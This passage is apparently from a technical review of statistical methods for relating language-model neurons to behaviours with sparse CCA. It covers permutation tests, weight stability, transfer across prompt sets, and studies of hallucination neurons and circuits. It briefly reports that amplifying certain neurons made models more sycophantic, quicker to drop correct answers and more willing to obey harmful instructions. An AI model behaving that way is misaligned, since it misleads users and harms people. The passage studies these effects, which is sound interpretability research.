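The same study also tested the effect of putting related rows on both sides of the split. Duplicating 20% of the people raised the correlation for attention problems by 0.28. Splitting up families raised it by only 0.02, and even in a dataset made up entirely of twins the gains were 0.02 to 0.04. The effect of splitting up prompt families therefore depends on whether paraphrases are more like duplicates or twins. Their activations are probably closer to duplicates, and it is easy to keep each family on one side of the split.

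### Shuffling the rows and repeating everything

A permutation test shows how high the correlation could be by chance. The researcher shuffles the rows of the behaviour table, so that each prompt's activations sit next to another prompt's scores, and reruns the whole pipeline, including selection and tuning. After many shuffles,

p = (1 + number of shuffled results at least as high as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles)

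With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001.

Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, show why the shuffled runs have to repeat every step. They applied the method of an earlier study, which had used CCA to divide depression into four subtypes, to brain scans and 17 symptom scores from 187 people with depression or anxiety. They kept the 150 of 37,675 brain connectivity measures that correlated most strongly with any symptom, then ran ordinary CCA. The first two canonical correlations were 0.99 and 0.97 (the paper gives the second as 0.98 in one passage). Under ten-fold cross-validation, with the selection repeated inside each training set, the correlations fell to 0.07 and −0.07.

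A standard significance formula, which does not account for the selection, gave p-values below 0.0001. The permutation test, which repeated the selection for each of 1,999 shuffles, gave p-values of 0.64 and 0.99. The correlations would have been unremarkable even without selection, because the formulas used earlier give a top correlation of about 0.99 for unrelated tables with 150 and 17 columns and 187 rows.

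Despite this, the relation in the original study could still be real. The original study's patients were more severely ill, and a separate group of 92 patients gave some indirect support. But the study did not test its canonical correlations on that group, and its fitted values of 0.95 and 0.91 are weak evidence by themselves.

Repeating the whole procedure for every shuffle can take a lot of computation. One nested cross-validation took 3,010 fits in the earlier example, so 999 shuffles would take about three million. A faster option is to set aside one test set, fit the weights once, and shuffle only the test rows. This is valid because the weights don't depend on those rows, but the result applies to a single split, which the researcher must choose in advance. *Neurocognitive characterization of behaviour and mental illness through time-varying brain network analysis* instead used three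 random splits and reported the one with the highest test association. If there were no real relation and the splits were independent, at least one of the three would reach p < 0.05 about 14% of the time.

Rows from the same prompt family are not interchangeable with other rows, which complicates the shuffling. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* describes two solutions. Whole-block shuffling moves a family's scores together to another family of the same size, while within-block shuffling exchanges scores only between prompts in the same family.

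Shuffling whole blocks and shuffling within blocks test different claims. Suppose each block holds the prompts from one template, and medical templates activate medical neurons and usually lead to refusals. Shuffling whole blocks breaks this link, so the relation can be significant. Shuffling within blocks preserves the link in every shuffled dataset, so a significant result means that the neurons are also related to refusal among prompts from the same template. *Multi-level block permutation* reports that shuffling in blocks controls false positives even when rows depend strongly on each other, but loses some statistical power.

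Shuffling rows is also unreliable for later canonical pairs. Winkler, Renaud and colleagues (2020), in *Permutation Inference for Canonical Correlation Analysis*, found that it gives too many false positives for every pair after the first, because the shuffled tables still contain the variation that earlier pairs have explained. They recommend testing the pairs in order, removing each significant pair before testing the next, and stopping at the first pair that isn't significant.

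Winkler and colleagues found a similar problem with confounds. Regressing out a confound makes each adjusted row depend slightly on all the others, so simple shuffling again produces too many false positives. They transform the adjusted rows into a smaller set that can be shuffled safely. The dependence should be slight with one or two confounds and thousands of prompts, but it may matter with dozens of topic indicators and a few hundred prompts. Both of their methods are for ordinary CCA with more rows than columns, so a sparse analysis of 14,336 neurons would have to adapt them.

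### Significant correlations with unreliable weights

A permutation test of the correlation does not test the individual weights. Kessler and Levina mention an extension of Winkler's method to loadings, which are the correlations between each original column and the canonical variable. Loadings are easier to interpret than weights, but a test of the loadings does not test the weights either.

In *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares*, Helmer, Warrington and colleagues (2024) found that weights can be unreliable even when the correlation is significant. They related brain scans to behaviour in 948 people, after reducing each table to 100 principal components. The correlation was significant in a permutation test (p ≤ 0.003). But when they fitted CCA separately to two groups with no people in common, the two sets of weights bore little resemblance to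 each other. In a second dataset, with 20,000 people from the UK Biobank health study, the weights from separate groups were almost identical.

In their simulations, where the true weights were known, ordinary CCA needed about 50 rows per column, counting the columns of both tables, when the true correlation was 0.3. That many rows gave a 90% chance of detecting the relation and kept the errors in the correlation and the weights below 10%. Studies of brain and behaviour typically had about five rows per column. Across 100 published analyses, the number of rows per column alone predicted the reported correlations with an R² of 0.83, so those correlations may reflect sample size more than anything about the brain.

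The simulations also show that held-out correlations underestimate the true canonical correlation by about as much as fitted correlations overestimate it. With few rows, the weights are inaccurate and therefore predict poorly. A held-out correlation of 0.2 thus measures only how well these particular weights work, and better weights may exist.

In *Stability test of canonical correlation analysis for studying brain‐behavior relationships*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) repeatedly split 936 healthy adults into two halves and ran CCA on each, relating 50 components of personal and behavioural data to between 50 and 450 components of brain data. With 50 brain components, the first canonical correlation for grey matter volume was about 0.89, and it reached 1 with 400. With 400, the correlations in the two halves were almost identical, but the agreement between their loadings ranged from almost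 none to nearly 0.8. Getting the same correlation twice is therefore not evidence of a reliable relation if both analyses overfit.

Much of the 0.89 correlation came from gender, height and weight, three columns of the personal data. Without them, the correlation with 50 brain components fell to about 0.65. The original correlation was real and would have passed a held-out test, but it was largely between brain volume and body size. Correlations produced by confounds such as prompt length can pass a held-out test in the same way.

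A larger study had more encouraging results. Wang, McPherson and colleagues (2026), in *Replicability of multivariate brain-behaviour associations depends on clinical profile*, drew samples of 50 to 20,257 people from the UK Biobank and tested each fit on a separate half of the data. With 50 people, the correlation from ordinary CCA averaged 1.00 on the training rows and −0.03 on the test rows. The test correlation differed from zero only with at least 213 people, and exceeded the results from shuffled data only with at least 487. With the largest samples, it was 0.33. The strongest loadings were fairly stable from about 500 people.

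The figure of 487 people can't be applied directly to neurons, because the researchers had first reduced each table to 20 components. That leaves about 12 people per column, which is fewer than Helmer and colleagues recommend, but their criterion is also stricter. The number of people needed also depended on who was sampled. With 487 people who had a history of psychoactive substance use, the test correlation averaged 0.24. With the same number of healthy people it averaged only 0.15, and reaching 0.24 required 1,116 of them. Using prompts that vary more in the behaviour of interest may similarly reduce the number of prompts needed.

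Despite this evidence, many studies do not test on held-out rows. Vieira, Bolton and colleagues (2024) reviewed 39 studies that used CCA or partial least squares, a related method that maximises covariance, in *Multivariate brain-behaviour associations in psychiatric disorders*. They rated 80% of the studies at high risk of bias for having too few people per variable, and 68% for testing the relation only on the data used to fit it.

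A good stability check for a sparse analysis is to split the prompt families into two halves and run the whole pipeline on each. The researcher can then compare the two lists of neurons and correlate the two versions of u′x on a third set of prompts. If the lists differ but the two versions of u′x agree, near-duplicate neurons are a likely explanation. *A multiple hold-out framework for Sparse Partial Least Squares* (Monteiro, Rao and colleagues, 2016) tests reliability by fitting a sparse model to several splits of the data. *Multiple Holdouts With Stability* also uses stability to help choose the model, then evaluates the model by its held-out correlation. Using stability this way can help when several penalties predict about equally well but select very different neurons.

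### How a change of prompts changes the weights

A result can be significant, stable and accurate on held-out rows and still fail on a second dataset. The earlier network, with three features in two neurons and their directions 120 degrees apart, illustrates this. Suppose feature 1 is French text, feature 2 is an angry user and feature 3 is computer code, and the behavioural measure follows anger exactly. Only the prompts change between the two datasets.

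| Prompts | Canonical vector | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| French, anger and code all occur | (−0.5, 0.866) | 0.816 |
| Code never occurs | (0, 1) | 1 |
| French never occurs | (−0.866, 0.5) | 1 |

The best weights have to cancel whichever other features vary. French lies entirely along neuron 1, so when there is no code, neuron 2 alone gives a perfect reading of anger. When there is code but no French, cancelling the code takes both neurons. When both occur, two neurons can't cancel them both without cancelling anger too, so the best weights leave some French or code in the reading.

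A researcher whose prompts contain no code would get an ideal sparse result, a single neuron with a held-out correlation of 1. More prompts of the same kind would only confirm it. The next table shows the results of applying the weights from each dataset, unchanged, to the others.

| Prompts used to fit the weights | Tested with all three features | Tested without code | Tested without French |
|---|---|---|---|
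| All three features | 0.816 | 0.894 | 0.894 |
| No code | 0.707 | 1 | 0.707 |
| No French | 0.707 | 0.707 | 1 |

The one-neuron answer's correlation drops to 0.707 in both of the other datasets, because neuron 2 carries anger minus code in equal parts. The weights from the first dataset correlate better on the other two than on the dataset they were fitted to, but weights fitted to those two would reach a correlation of 1. Comparing the original weights with a new fit on the second dataset is therefore a better test of transfer than comparing them with their original correlation.

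This can also happen when code is present. If its variance is a tenth of the others', the best weights are about (−0.08, 1), and dropping neuron 1 lowers the correlation only from 0.957 to 0.953, so most penalties would drop that neuron.

Orthogonal features would not cause this shift. If every other feature is at right angles to w_j, the direction of the feature that the behaviour follows, then making one of them rarer changes the variance only in directions perpendicular to w_j. The inverse in u ∝ Σ_x⁻¹w_j then changes at most the length of w_j, so u still points along w_j. This is true even if the features are rotated away from the neuron axes, although u then has many nonzero weights, which are the same in every dataset.

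In superposition the feature directions can't all be orthogonal, so changing the mix of prompts can cause some shift. A few features with overlapping directions can have the same effect even without superposition.

The activation pattern, Σ_x u, is more stable than the weights. In all three datasets it is proportional to (−0.5, 0.866), the direction of anger, even though the weights differ. If the patterns match but the weights don't, the network probably represents the behaviour's feature in the same way, and the other features have changed. As before, this works only if the features are uncorrelated.

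### Same weights, same neurons or the same search result

When researchers say that a sparse relation transfers to a second dataset, they can mean that the old weights still work, that the old neurons work with new weights, or that a new search finds the same neurons.

To test the weights, the researcher keeps u and v fixed, along with the standard deviations used for scaling. If a neuron varies twice as much in the second dataset, standardising it again would halve its effective weight. A monitor that has to work on new prompts without retraining needs to pass this test. In *Canonical correlation analysis for multi-omics*, Jiang, Aguet and colleagues (2023) applied sparse CCA to protein and DNA methylation data from two groups of people, and canonical variables learned from one group retained explanatory power in the other.

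To test the neurons, the researcher keeps only the selected columns, fits new weights on part of the second dataset, and calculates the correlation on the rest. Twelve neurons and four behaviours make 16 columns, which requires about 800 rows under the rule of 50 rows per column. In superposition, almost any neuron may carry a little of the relevant feature, so the researcher compares the result with those from random sets of 12 neurons with similar variances and firing rates. A comparison with a fit that can use all the neurons shows how much the restriction to 12 lowers the correlation.

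The third test repeats the whole search on the second dataset and counts how many neurons the two lists share. Studies of neuron overlap between question-answering datasets measure the same thing. Two random lists of 12 from 14,336 neurons would share 0.01 neurons on average, so almost any overlap is above chance. A more useful baseline is the overlap between lists from two samples of the first dataset, each the same size as the second dataset. If those lists share only five of 12 neurons, an overlap of four with the second dataset doesn't indicate that the relevant neurons have changed.

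Counting overlap can also exaggerate disagreement. *Brain-behaviour modes of covariation in healthy and clinically depressed young people* compared two ways of validating a CCA. They ranked the variables very similarly, but of the top 40 brain variables from each, only 11 appeared in both lists. The same was true of the behavioural variables. Some of the correlations used for the ranking differed only in the fourth decimal place, so tiny changes could move a variable on or off the list.

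The three tests can give different results. In the anger example, the weights fitted on prompts with all three features give a correlation of 0.894 on prompts without French. Refitting the same two neurons raises it to 1, and a new search selects both neurons again, so only the choice of neurons transfers. The one-neuron result from prompts without code fails all three tests on the same data. Its correlation is 0.707, refitting can't raise that because it only rescales the neuron, and a new search selects two neurons.

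### When to pool two datasets

A second dataset can also supply more rows for the fit, provided that both come from the same network. Fu and Jiang (2026), in *Minimax and Adaptive Transfer Learning for Sparse Canonical Correlation Analysis*, worked out when this helps. They call the dataset of interest the target, with n₀ rows, and the additional datasets sources, with n₁ useful rows in total. With constants left out, the smallest error that any method can guarantee on the target is

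s_u (r + log(ep/s_u)) / ((n₀ + n₁) rho²) + the smaller of r h²/rho² and s_u (r + log(ep/s_u)) / (n₀ rho²)

The first term is the earlier minimax rate with the rows of all the datasets combined, so it shrinks as the researcher adds source rows. The second term is the error due to differences between the datasets. Each dataset has a covariance matrix of all its columns, neurons and behaviours together. Fu and Jiang define h as an upper bound on the largest singular value of the difference between the source's matrix and the target's. Adding source rows doesn't reduce the bias h²/rho². But the second term can't exceed the error from using the target alone, because the researcher can always ignore the sources.

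Suppose 20 neurons matter, rho is 0.5, and the researcher has 2,000 target prompts and 18,000 source prompts. With constants set to 1, using the target prompts alone gives an error of about 0.34. Pooling reduces it to 0.04 if h is 0.05, but only to 0.19 if h is 0.2. Once h exceeds about 0.28, pooling no longer helps. With more target prompts, the sources have to be more similar to the target to be useful.

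In the anger example, removing code from the prompts gives an h of 1, the full variance of the missing feature. Fitting to a pool of equal numbers of prompts without code and prompts without French gives the weights (−0.5, 0.866). These weights give a correlation of 0.894 in each dataset, whereas fitting each dataset separately would give 1 in both.

A large h doesn't always mean that the canonical vector has changed, since it can also come from neurons unrelated to the behaviour. Fu and Jiang acknowledge that their condition is stricter than necessary. Under a weaker version, the target's regression weights must fit the source almost as well as the source's own weights do, and the covariances must be similar only within small sets of columns.

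Measuring h directly isn't practical with so many neurons. Even if two datasets had identical true covariances, sampling noise with 14,336 uncorrelated neurons and 2,000 target prompts would produce an apparent h of around 10. Fu and Jiang instead use held-out target rows to decide what to pool:

1. Add one source at a time to the target's training rows, refit, and measure the correlation on held-out target rows. Rank the sources by how much they improve on the target alone.
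2. On a new split of the target rows, try the best source, the best two, and so on, as well as no source at all. Keep the option with the highest held-out correlation.
3. Fit the pooled weights and the target-only weights, and compare their errors on target rows. Use the target-only weights if the pooled ones are worse by more than a set margin.

Steps 2 and 3 both let the researcher decide not to pool. In simulations with ten sources, when only a few resembled the target, pooling all ten gave larger errors than using the target alone. Pooling only the similar sources gave much smaller errors, which fell further as the number of similar sources grew.

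Fu and Jiang also applied the method to gene activity and protein levels in 125 people with oesophageal cancer, with data on four other cancers as possible sources. The first held-out canonical correlation averaged 0.71 with the target data alone, 0.79 with all the sources pooled and 0.85 with selected sources. The second was between 0.18 and 0.26 for all three methods. Each test set had only 25 people. In a sample that small, two unrelated sums would have an average absolute correlation of about 0.16, so the second pair may be mostly noise.

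The theory assumes Gaussian data and well-conditioned covariances, neither of which is likely for neurons, so the comparison on held-out target rows is a better guide than the formula. However, that comparison doesn't show that the relation is the same in both datasets, because pooled weights can predict better just by being less noisy, even if they are slightly biased. A researcher who also wants to test transfer therefore needs to do so before pooling, or set aside part of the second dataset and pool only the rest.

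## What experiments on language models have found

Searches of arXiv and the web in December 2026 found no study that applies sparse CCA to a language model's neurons and several behavioural measures. Researchers do use CCA on language models to compare one set of activations with another. *Discovering Language-neutral Sub-networks in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) describes a common approach, which averages all the canonical correlations into one similarity score. Variants of this score are popular because they don't change when either set of activations is linearly transformed, but this also means they can't show which neurons matter.

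The closest evidence comes from studies of a single behaviour. CCA with one behavioural measure is a regression, and for a yes-or-no behaviour the natural counterpart of sparse CCA is logistic regression with an L1 (lasso) penalty. These studies show how well a few neurons predict a behaviour and how much the choice of neurons depends on the data, but they can't show whether a blend of behaviours would need fewer neurons than each behaviour alone.

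### Early results with sparse probes

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, trained probes that could use at most k neurons, with k ranging from 256 down to 1. They tested over 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

In early layers, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that could distinguish "social security" almost perfectly from phrases containing only one of the two words. On a wider range of text, these neurons also fired for many unrelated phrases. Adding the activations of three of them separated "social security" from nearly everything else. The feature was therefore in superposition, but a few neurons were still enough to read it. In middle layers, some neurons seemed dedicated to a single context, such as French text or Go code. The researchers don't claim to have proved this, because a neuron might also respond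 to something too rare to appear in their samples.

Larger models used fewer neurons per feature on average. As models grew, some features gained a dedicated neuron, others split into narrower features, and many stayed the same. Switching off one French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model, but by only 0.2% in the largest.

### Predicting hallucinations

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *H-Neurons* that hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers, can be predicted from fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons. This is the best-known recent claim that a few neurons are enough to predict a behaviour.

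The researchers sampled ten answers from the model to each of a set of trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. They kept 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly all ten times and 1,000 that it answered wrongly all ten times, which excluded questions with mixed results. GPT-4o then marked the tokens that contained the answer, rather than filler such as "The answer is".

Instead of raw activations, they used a contribution score. If h_j is the activation of hidden unit j, W_j is the column of the output matrix that it multiplies, and Wh is the output of the whole layer, the score is

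c_j = ‖h_j W_j‖ / ‖Wh‖

The numerator is the length of the vector that neuron j adds to the output, so a very active neuron with small output weights gets a low score. The scores in a layer don't have to add up to 1, because the vectors from different neurons can partly cancel. The score also doesn't depend on the activation's sign.

For each response, the researchers averaged the scores over the answer tokens and, separately, over all other tokens. They then fitted a classifier to the scores from every layer:

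minimise −Σ [y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P)] + τ Σ_j |u_j|

Here P is the predicted probability of a hallucination. The label y is 1 for the answer tokens of a false answer and 0 for all other tokens, including those of correct answers. This labelling makes the classifier less likely to select neurons that respond to any factual statement or to ordinary grammar.

The researchers chose the penalty that maximised the sum of the classifier's accuracy on held-out data and the model's accuracy on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. Their method therefore favours neurons whose suppression does little to reduce the model's TriviaQA accuracy. They call only the neurons with positive weights H-neurons. This excludes neurons with negative weights, including suppressors, so there can be fewer H-neurons than nonzero weights in the fitted vector.

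The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in percent, with the accuracy for the same number of random neurons in brackets. The test sets contain equal numbers of true and false answers, so guessing would score 50. NQ-Open contains general questions, BioASQ biomedical ones, and the last column is for questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented medicine.

| Model | Neurons selected per 100,000 | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented entities |
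|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 35 | 78.4 (61.7) | 71.5 (56.1) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 1 | 81.0 (61.1) | 71.3 (56.8) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 10 | 76.9 (62.0) | 70.7 (59.7) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 18 | 83.6 (65.2) | 68.6 (58.5) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 70.1 (56.1) | 63.3 (53.0) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
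| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 82.7 (68.4) | 67.2 (58.9) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

The lists are very short. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons, so two per 100,000 is about nine. The selected neurons beat the random ones in 23 of the 24 comparisons, even though the researchers trained the classifiers only on TriviaQA.

The exception is Llama-3.1-8B on invented entities, where the classifier scored 43.1%. If higher predictions still went with more hallucinations, the classifier would score at least 50% on balanced data, even with a badly placed cutoff. So either the relation reversed for these questions, or the test set was small enough for chance to explain the score.

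Random neurons are a useful but fairly weak baseline. Classifiers that use them reach 56% to 68% on TriviaQA, which suggests that many neurons carry some information about errors. Testing whether a few neurons are enough also requires a comparison with a classifier that can use every neuron. If all 458,752 neurons reached 71%, then nine would be nearly as good, but if they reached 90%, the nine would miss most of the relation between activations and errors. Gao, Chen and colleagues compare their classifiers only with random neurons, so their results show that a few neurons are informative but not that they are enough.

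They also applied each classifier to the base model that the chat model was trained from. The classifiers still ranked false answers above true ones better than chance in all six models. A list of neurons from one model normally can't be used in another, but the chat model's training started from the base model's weights, so neuron 512 is the same unit in both.

### How much the neurons depend on the sample

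In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the method would pick the same neurons again. They used Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical model from the same family. Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers of 10,240 neurons each, or 348,160 candidates in total. They fitted a separate classifier for each of three datasets, TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open, and labelled whole responses instead of tokens. In Gemma, the classifiers selected nine neurons for TriviaQA, eight for BioASQ and four for NQ-Open.

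Their audit consists of five diagnostics:

1. For each selected neuron, find its highest correlation with any neuron outside the list.
2. Refit the classifier on at least five random resamples of the training data and compare the lists.
3. Refit with only the squared penalty from the elastic net (an L2 penalty), and check whether the same neurons rank highest.
4. Change the activity of the selected neurons, and do the same to random neurons from the same layers.
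5. Repeat the selection on other datasets and models and compare the lists.

The overlap score for two lists is the number of neurons in both divided by the number in at least one, so identical lists score 1. The table shows the first three diagnostics for Gemma. The TriviaQA row comes from a second run, which selected ten neurons instead of nine.

| Dataset | Neurons selected | With a correlation above 0.7 outside the list | Overlap between resamples | Also top-ranked with an L2 penalty |
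|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 1 |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 2 |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0 |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 were closely correlated with a neuron outside the list. The highest correlations ranged from 0.61 to 0.97. Two neurons correlated at 0.97 are practically interchangeable, but at 0.7 they share only about half their variance, so "near-duplicate" describes some pairs better than others. Cavus and colleagues don't report how often random neurons have such a close match, so we can't tell whether the selected neurons are unusual, though a selected neuron can have a substitute either way.

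The resampling results are what we would expect from a lasso on correlated neurons. An overlap of 0.47 means that two lists of ten share about six neurons. Random resamples of one dataset have many rows in common, so two fresh sets of questions would probably give lists that overlap even less. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found a similar average overlap of 0.47 when they changed only the random seed used to fit their classifiers.

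Cavus and colleagues conclude that the selected neurons are predictive but not unique. They also say that their detection results exceed the original ones, but the comparison is unequal because they measure improvement as AUC minus 0.5, whereas Gao, Chen and colleagues report accuracy and compare it with that of random neurons. The closest match to the original measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on true and false answers. For Gemma, this was 71% on TriviaQA, compared with 77% in the original. For a classifier trained on TriviaQA, it was 78% on BioASQ and 65% on NQ-Open, compared with 71% on both in the original. These results support the claim that a few neurons can detect hallucinations, but they don't clearly improve on the original results.

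### Predictions transfer better than neuron lists

The fifth diagnostic compares lists from different datasets. In Gemma, the lists for TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, an overlap of 0.286. TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one neuron, an overlap of 0.077, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none.

Cavus and colleagues describe the first two overlaps as significant, but only compared with random lists. Lists from different datasets overlapped less than lists from resamples of TriviaQA alone (0.47) or BioASQ alone (0.69). The datasets therefore seem to differ, but unstable selection probably accounts for part of the disagreement.

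The classifiers themselves transferred better. The next table shows the AUC in Gemma for each pair of datasets, where 0.5 is chance.

| Trained on | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on BioASQ | Tested on NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.811 | 0.868 | 0.721 |
| BioASQ | 0.626 | 0.969 | 0.646 |
| NQ-Open | 0.684 | 0.809 | 0.702 |

The classifier trained on NQ-Open reached 0.809 on BioASQ, although the neuron lists for the two datasets did not overlap. Different neurons can therefore carry much of the same information.

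The BioASQ classifier was the most accurate on its own dataset but the worst on the other two, where its balanced accuracy was 0.50, no better than guessing. Its AUCs on those datasets were 0.63 and 0.65, so its scores still tended to rank true answers above false ones, but the cutoff no longer separated them. Anyone using such a classifier as a monitor would have to reset the cutoff for each new kind of question.

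Vaddi and Vaddi tested more distant tasks, using five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They took 1,000 questions from each of six areas: general knowledge, law, financial sentiment, school science, moral judgement and security flaws in code. The average AUC was 0.783 within an area but only 0.563 between areas. AUCs between law and science were higher than that average, at about 0.70 in one direction and 0.72 in the other.

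They conclude that hallucination involves different neurons in different areas. However, they counted every wrong answer as a hallucination, and a model that misjudges the tone of a financial report hasn't necessarily made anything up. Their tasks also differ in format, while all three datasets in the audit ask short factual questions. The results of both studies fit the simpler explanation that transfer weakens as tasks become less alike.

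In some cases, the relation reversed. In Nemotron-Mini-4B, a classifier trained on code had an AUC of 0.21 on moral questions, so it tended to flag correct answers. Some of these test sets were small, with as few as 26 questions, so individual results may be unreliable.

The prompt format also changed which neurons the classifiers selected. When Vaddi and Vaddi asked the models to reason step by step on the general knowledge questions, the number of selected neurons fell from 131 to 55 in Nemotron but rose from 71 to 171 in Phi-3.5-mini. The size of the support therefore depends on the prompt as well as the network.

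### Switching the neurons off

All three research groups also intervened on the neurons they had selected. Gao, Chen and colleagues multiplied the activations of their H-neurons by a factor between 0 and 3 while the model answered. They measured how readily it accepted false premises, followed misleading passages, abandoned correct answers when a user expressed doubt, and obeyed harmful instructions. All four tendencies generally increased with the factor, though not steadily in every model. The researchers conclude that H-neurons control a general tendency to comply.

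They describe no matched test with random neurons for these interventions, so the result is hard to interpret. Tripling the activity of any influential neurons could disrupt a model, and disruption would score as compliance on some of the measures. For example, a disrupted model might drop a correct answer for no particular reason after a user questions it.

Cavus and colleagues included random neurons, taking the same number from each layer. They measured accuracy on 500 held-out questions, with five random seeds.

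| Model and dataset | Unchanged | Selected neurons off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.482 |
| MedGemma, BioASQ | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.504 |

The paper reports that switching off the selected neurons has a larger causal effect than switching off random ones, but its significance test (p < 0.001 for Gemma) compares switching off the selected neurons with no intervention. In Gemma, accuracy fell by 2.4 points with the selected neurons off and by 1.4 points with random neurons off, a difference of about five questions in 500. In MedGemma, switching off random neurons changed accuracy by 1.8 points, twice as much as switching off the selected ones, though in the opposite direction. These results don't establish that the selected neurons have an effect beyond that of random neurons.

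The p-value may also be too small. In Gemma, accuracy varied by only about 0.004 between seeds, but it would typically vary by about 0.022 between separate samples of 500 questions, so all five seeds probably used the same questions. If the test pooled the seeds, it counted repeated answers to the same questions as independent evidence.

The direction of the effect is also ambiguous. Switching off these neurons lowered accuracy, whereas one might expect it to raise accuracy if they caused false answers. But the scoring counted refusals as wrong, so a model that replaced some lucky guesses with "I don't know" would lose accuracy even as it became more honest.

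Vaddi and Vaddi found no effect when they switched off the selected neurons in three models. On 200 held-out questions from each area, the rate of wrong answers within an area rose by 0.0019 (p = 0.316). Tripling the neurons' activity made equally little difference, and changing random neurons had practically no effect at any setting. They suggest that the selected neurons are markers of hallucination and that many other neurons together produce it.

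Redundancy could hide a neuron's real effect. Shilov and colleagues studied a group of six neurons that favour a vowel after "an". They switched off nearly all the other neurons in the same six layers, then tested every subset of the group on 100 prompts. With all six neurons off, the average KL divergence from the model's normal predictions was 4.56. With only the strongest neuron on, in layer 14, it fell to 0.68. But when the other five were on, switching off the layer 14 neuron left the divergence below 0.07, about the same as with all six on.

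An L1 penalty might well select only the strongest neuron from such a redundant group. Switching that neuron off would change almost nothing, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that it has no causal role. In a less redundant group, which copies names from earlier in the prompt, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

The group for "an" also had a much larger effect than random neurons. On 8,000 prompts ending in the article, switching off six random neurons usually changed the prediction very little. This contrast is far clearer than the one-point difference in Gemma.

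A matched test of a list from sparse CCA could work as follows:

1. Select the neurons using only the training prompts.
2. Draw 200 random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer and similar average contributions to the layer's output.
3. Switch off each set on the same held-out prompts and record the change in behaviour.
4. Calculate a p-value as in a permutation test, with the random sets in place of the shuffles.

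Matching the contributions matters because switching off a neuron that adds almost nothing to the output will have little effect. Sets drawn uniformly from the whole network, like those Vaddi and Vaddi used, would contain many such neurons and be too weak a comparison.

To allow for redundancy, the researcher can repeat the test with closely related neurons switched off along with each selected neuron, and enlarge the random sets in the same way. Cavus and colleagues also propose replacing the selected neurons with others that correlate strongly with them, but they have not yet run this control. If the replacements have the same effect, the behaviour depends on the cluster and not on the particular neurons selected.

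### Small circuits for subject-verb agreement

The strongest evidence that a few neurons can be enough comes from research on circuits, sets of units that together produce a behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B matches a verb to its subject. They used four templates to make pairs of prompts, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject, such as "The parent" and "The parents". They chose the neurons using 300 pairs per template and tested them on another 40.

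The behaviour score m is the model's preference for the correct form of the verb over the incorrect one, measured on the scale of its raw outputs (logits). To test a circuit, the researchers fix every unit outside it at its average activation. They then compute

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit active − m with nothing active) / (m for the full model − m with nothing active)

where "nothing active" means that every candidate unit is fixed at its average. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full model's preference. They also run the opposite test, called completeness, in which they fix the circuit and leave everything else active. A score near 0 means that the rest of the network can't do the task without the circuit.

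About 200 MLP neurons scored nearly perfectly on both tests. A neuron counted at two token positions is counted twice, so the number of different neurons may be smaller. The circuit also depends on the attention layers, which kept working normally during both tests.

Circuits made of hidden units were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs, although both describe the same computation. Arora and colleagues attribute the difference to the hidden units' privileged basis. Earlier comparisons had often used MLP outputs to represent "neurons", which exaggerated how much smaller circuits become with sparse autoencoder latents.

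The method for choosing neurons also mattered. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages a neuron's estimated effect over several steps between the two versions of a prompt. RelP, which was also tested, replaces the network's nonlinear steps with linear approximations and needs only one backward pass. With integrated gradients, circuits made of hidden units were still somewhat larger than those made of SAE latents, but with RelP the difference disappeared.

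In a second experiment, the researchers asked a chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing a given city. For Dallas, their method found 257 influential neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. Suppressing the neurons related to Texas made the model name other states' capitals. For most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single neuron in layer 23 changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

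### Why a small circuit doesn't imply a sparse canonical vector

These circuits don't show that sparse CCA would find a short list of neurons on varied prompts, because templates keep most things constant. As in the example with anger and code, the weights have to cancel only the features that vary. If every prompt is equally formal, a neuron that responds to both the subject's number and the text's formality is enough by itself, but on varied prompts the canonical vector needs other neurons to cancel the formality.

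The template makes the circuit tests easier in a similar way. Fixing a neuron at its average preserves whatever all the prompts have in common, such as the fact that a verb should come next, so the circuit only has to supply what differs between prompts. On varied text, the averages would preserve much less, and a circuit would probably need more neurons.

A circuit can also contain more or fewer neurons than the support of a canonical vector. If ten neurons pass a signal from layer to layer, all ten belong to the circuit, but a linear prediction may need only the last one. On the other hand, a suppressor neuron can receive a large weight without having any effect on the behaviour.

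Different prompts may also use different circuits. If a behaviour table covers 50 kinds of prompts and each kind relies on its own 20 neurons, a canonical vector for the whole table may need 1,000 neurons. At a correlation of 0.5, this would raise the minimax estimate for a single layer from about 690 prompts to about 19,000. Analysing each kind of prompt separately might recover its 20 neurons, if there are enough prompts of that kind.

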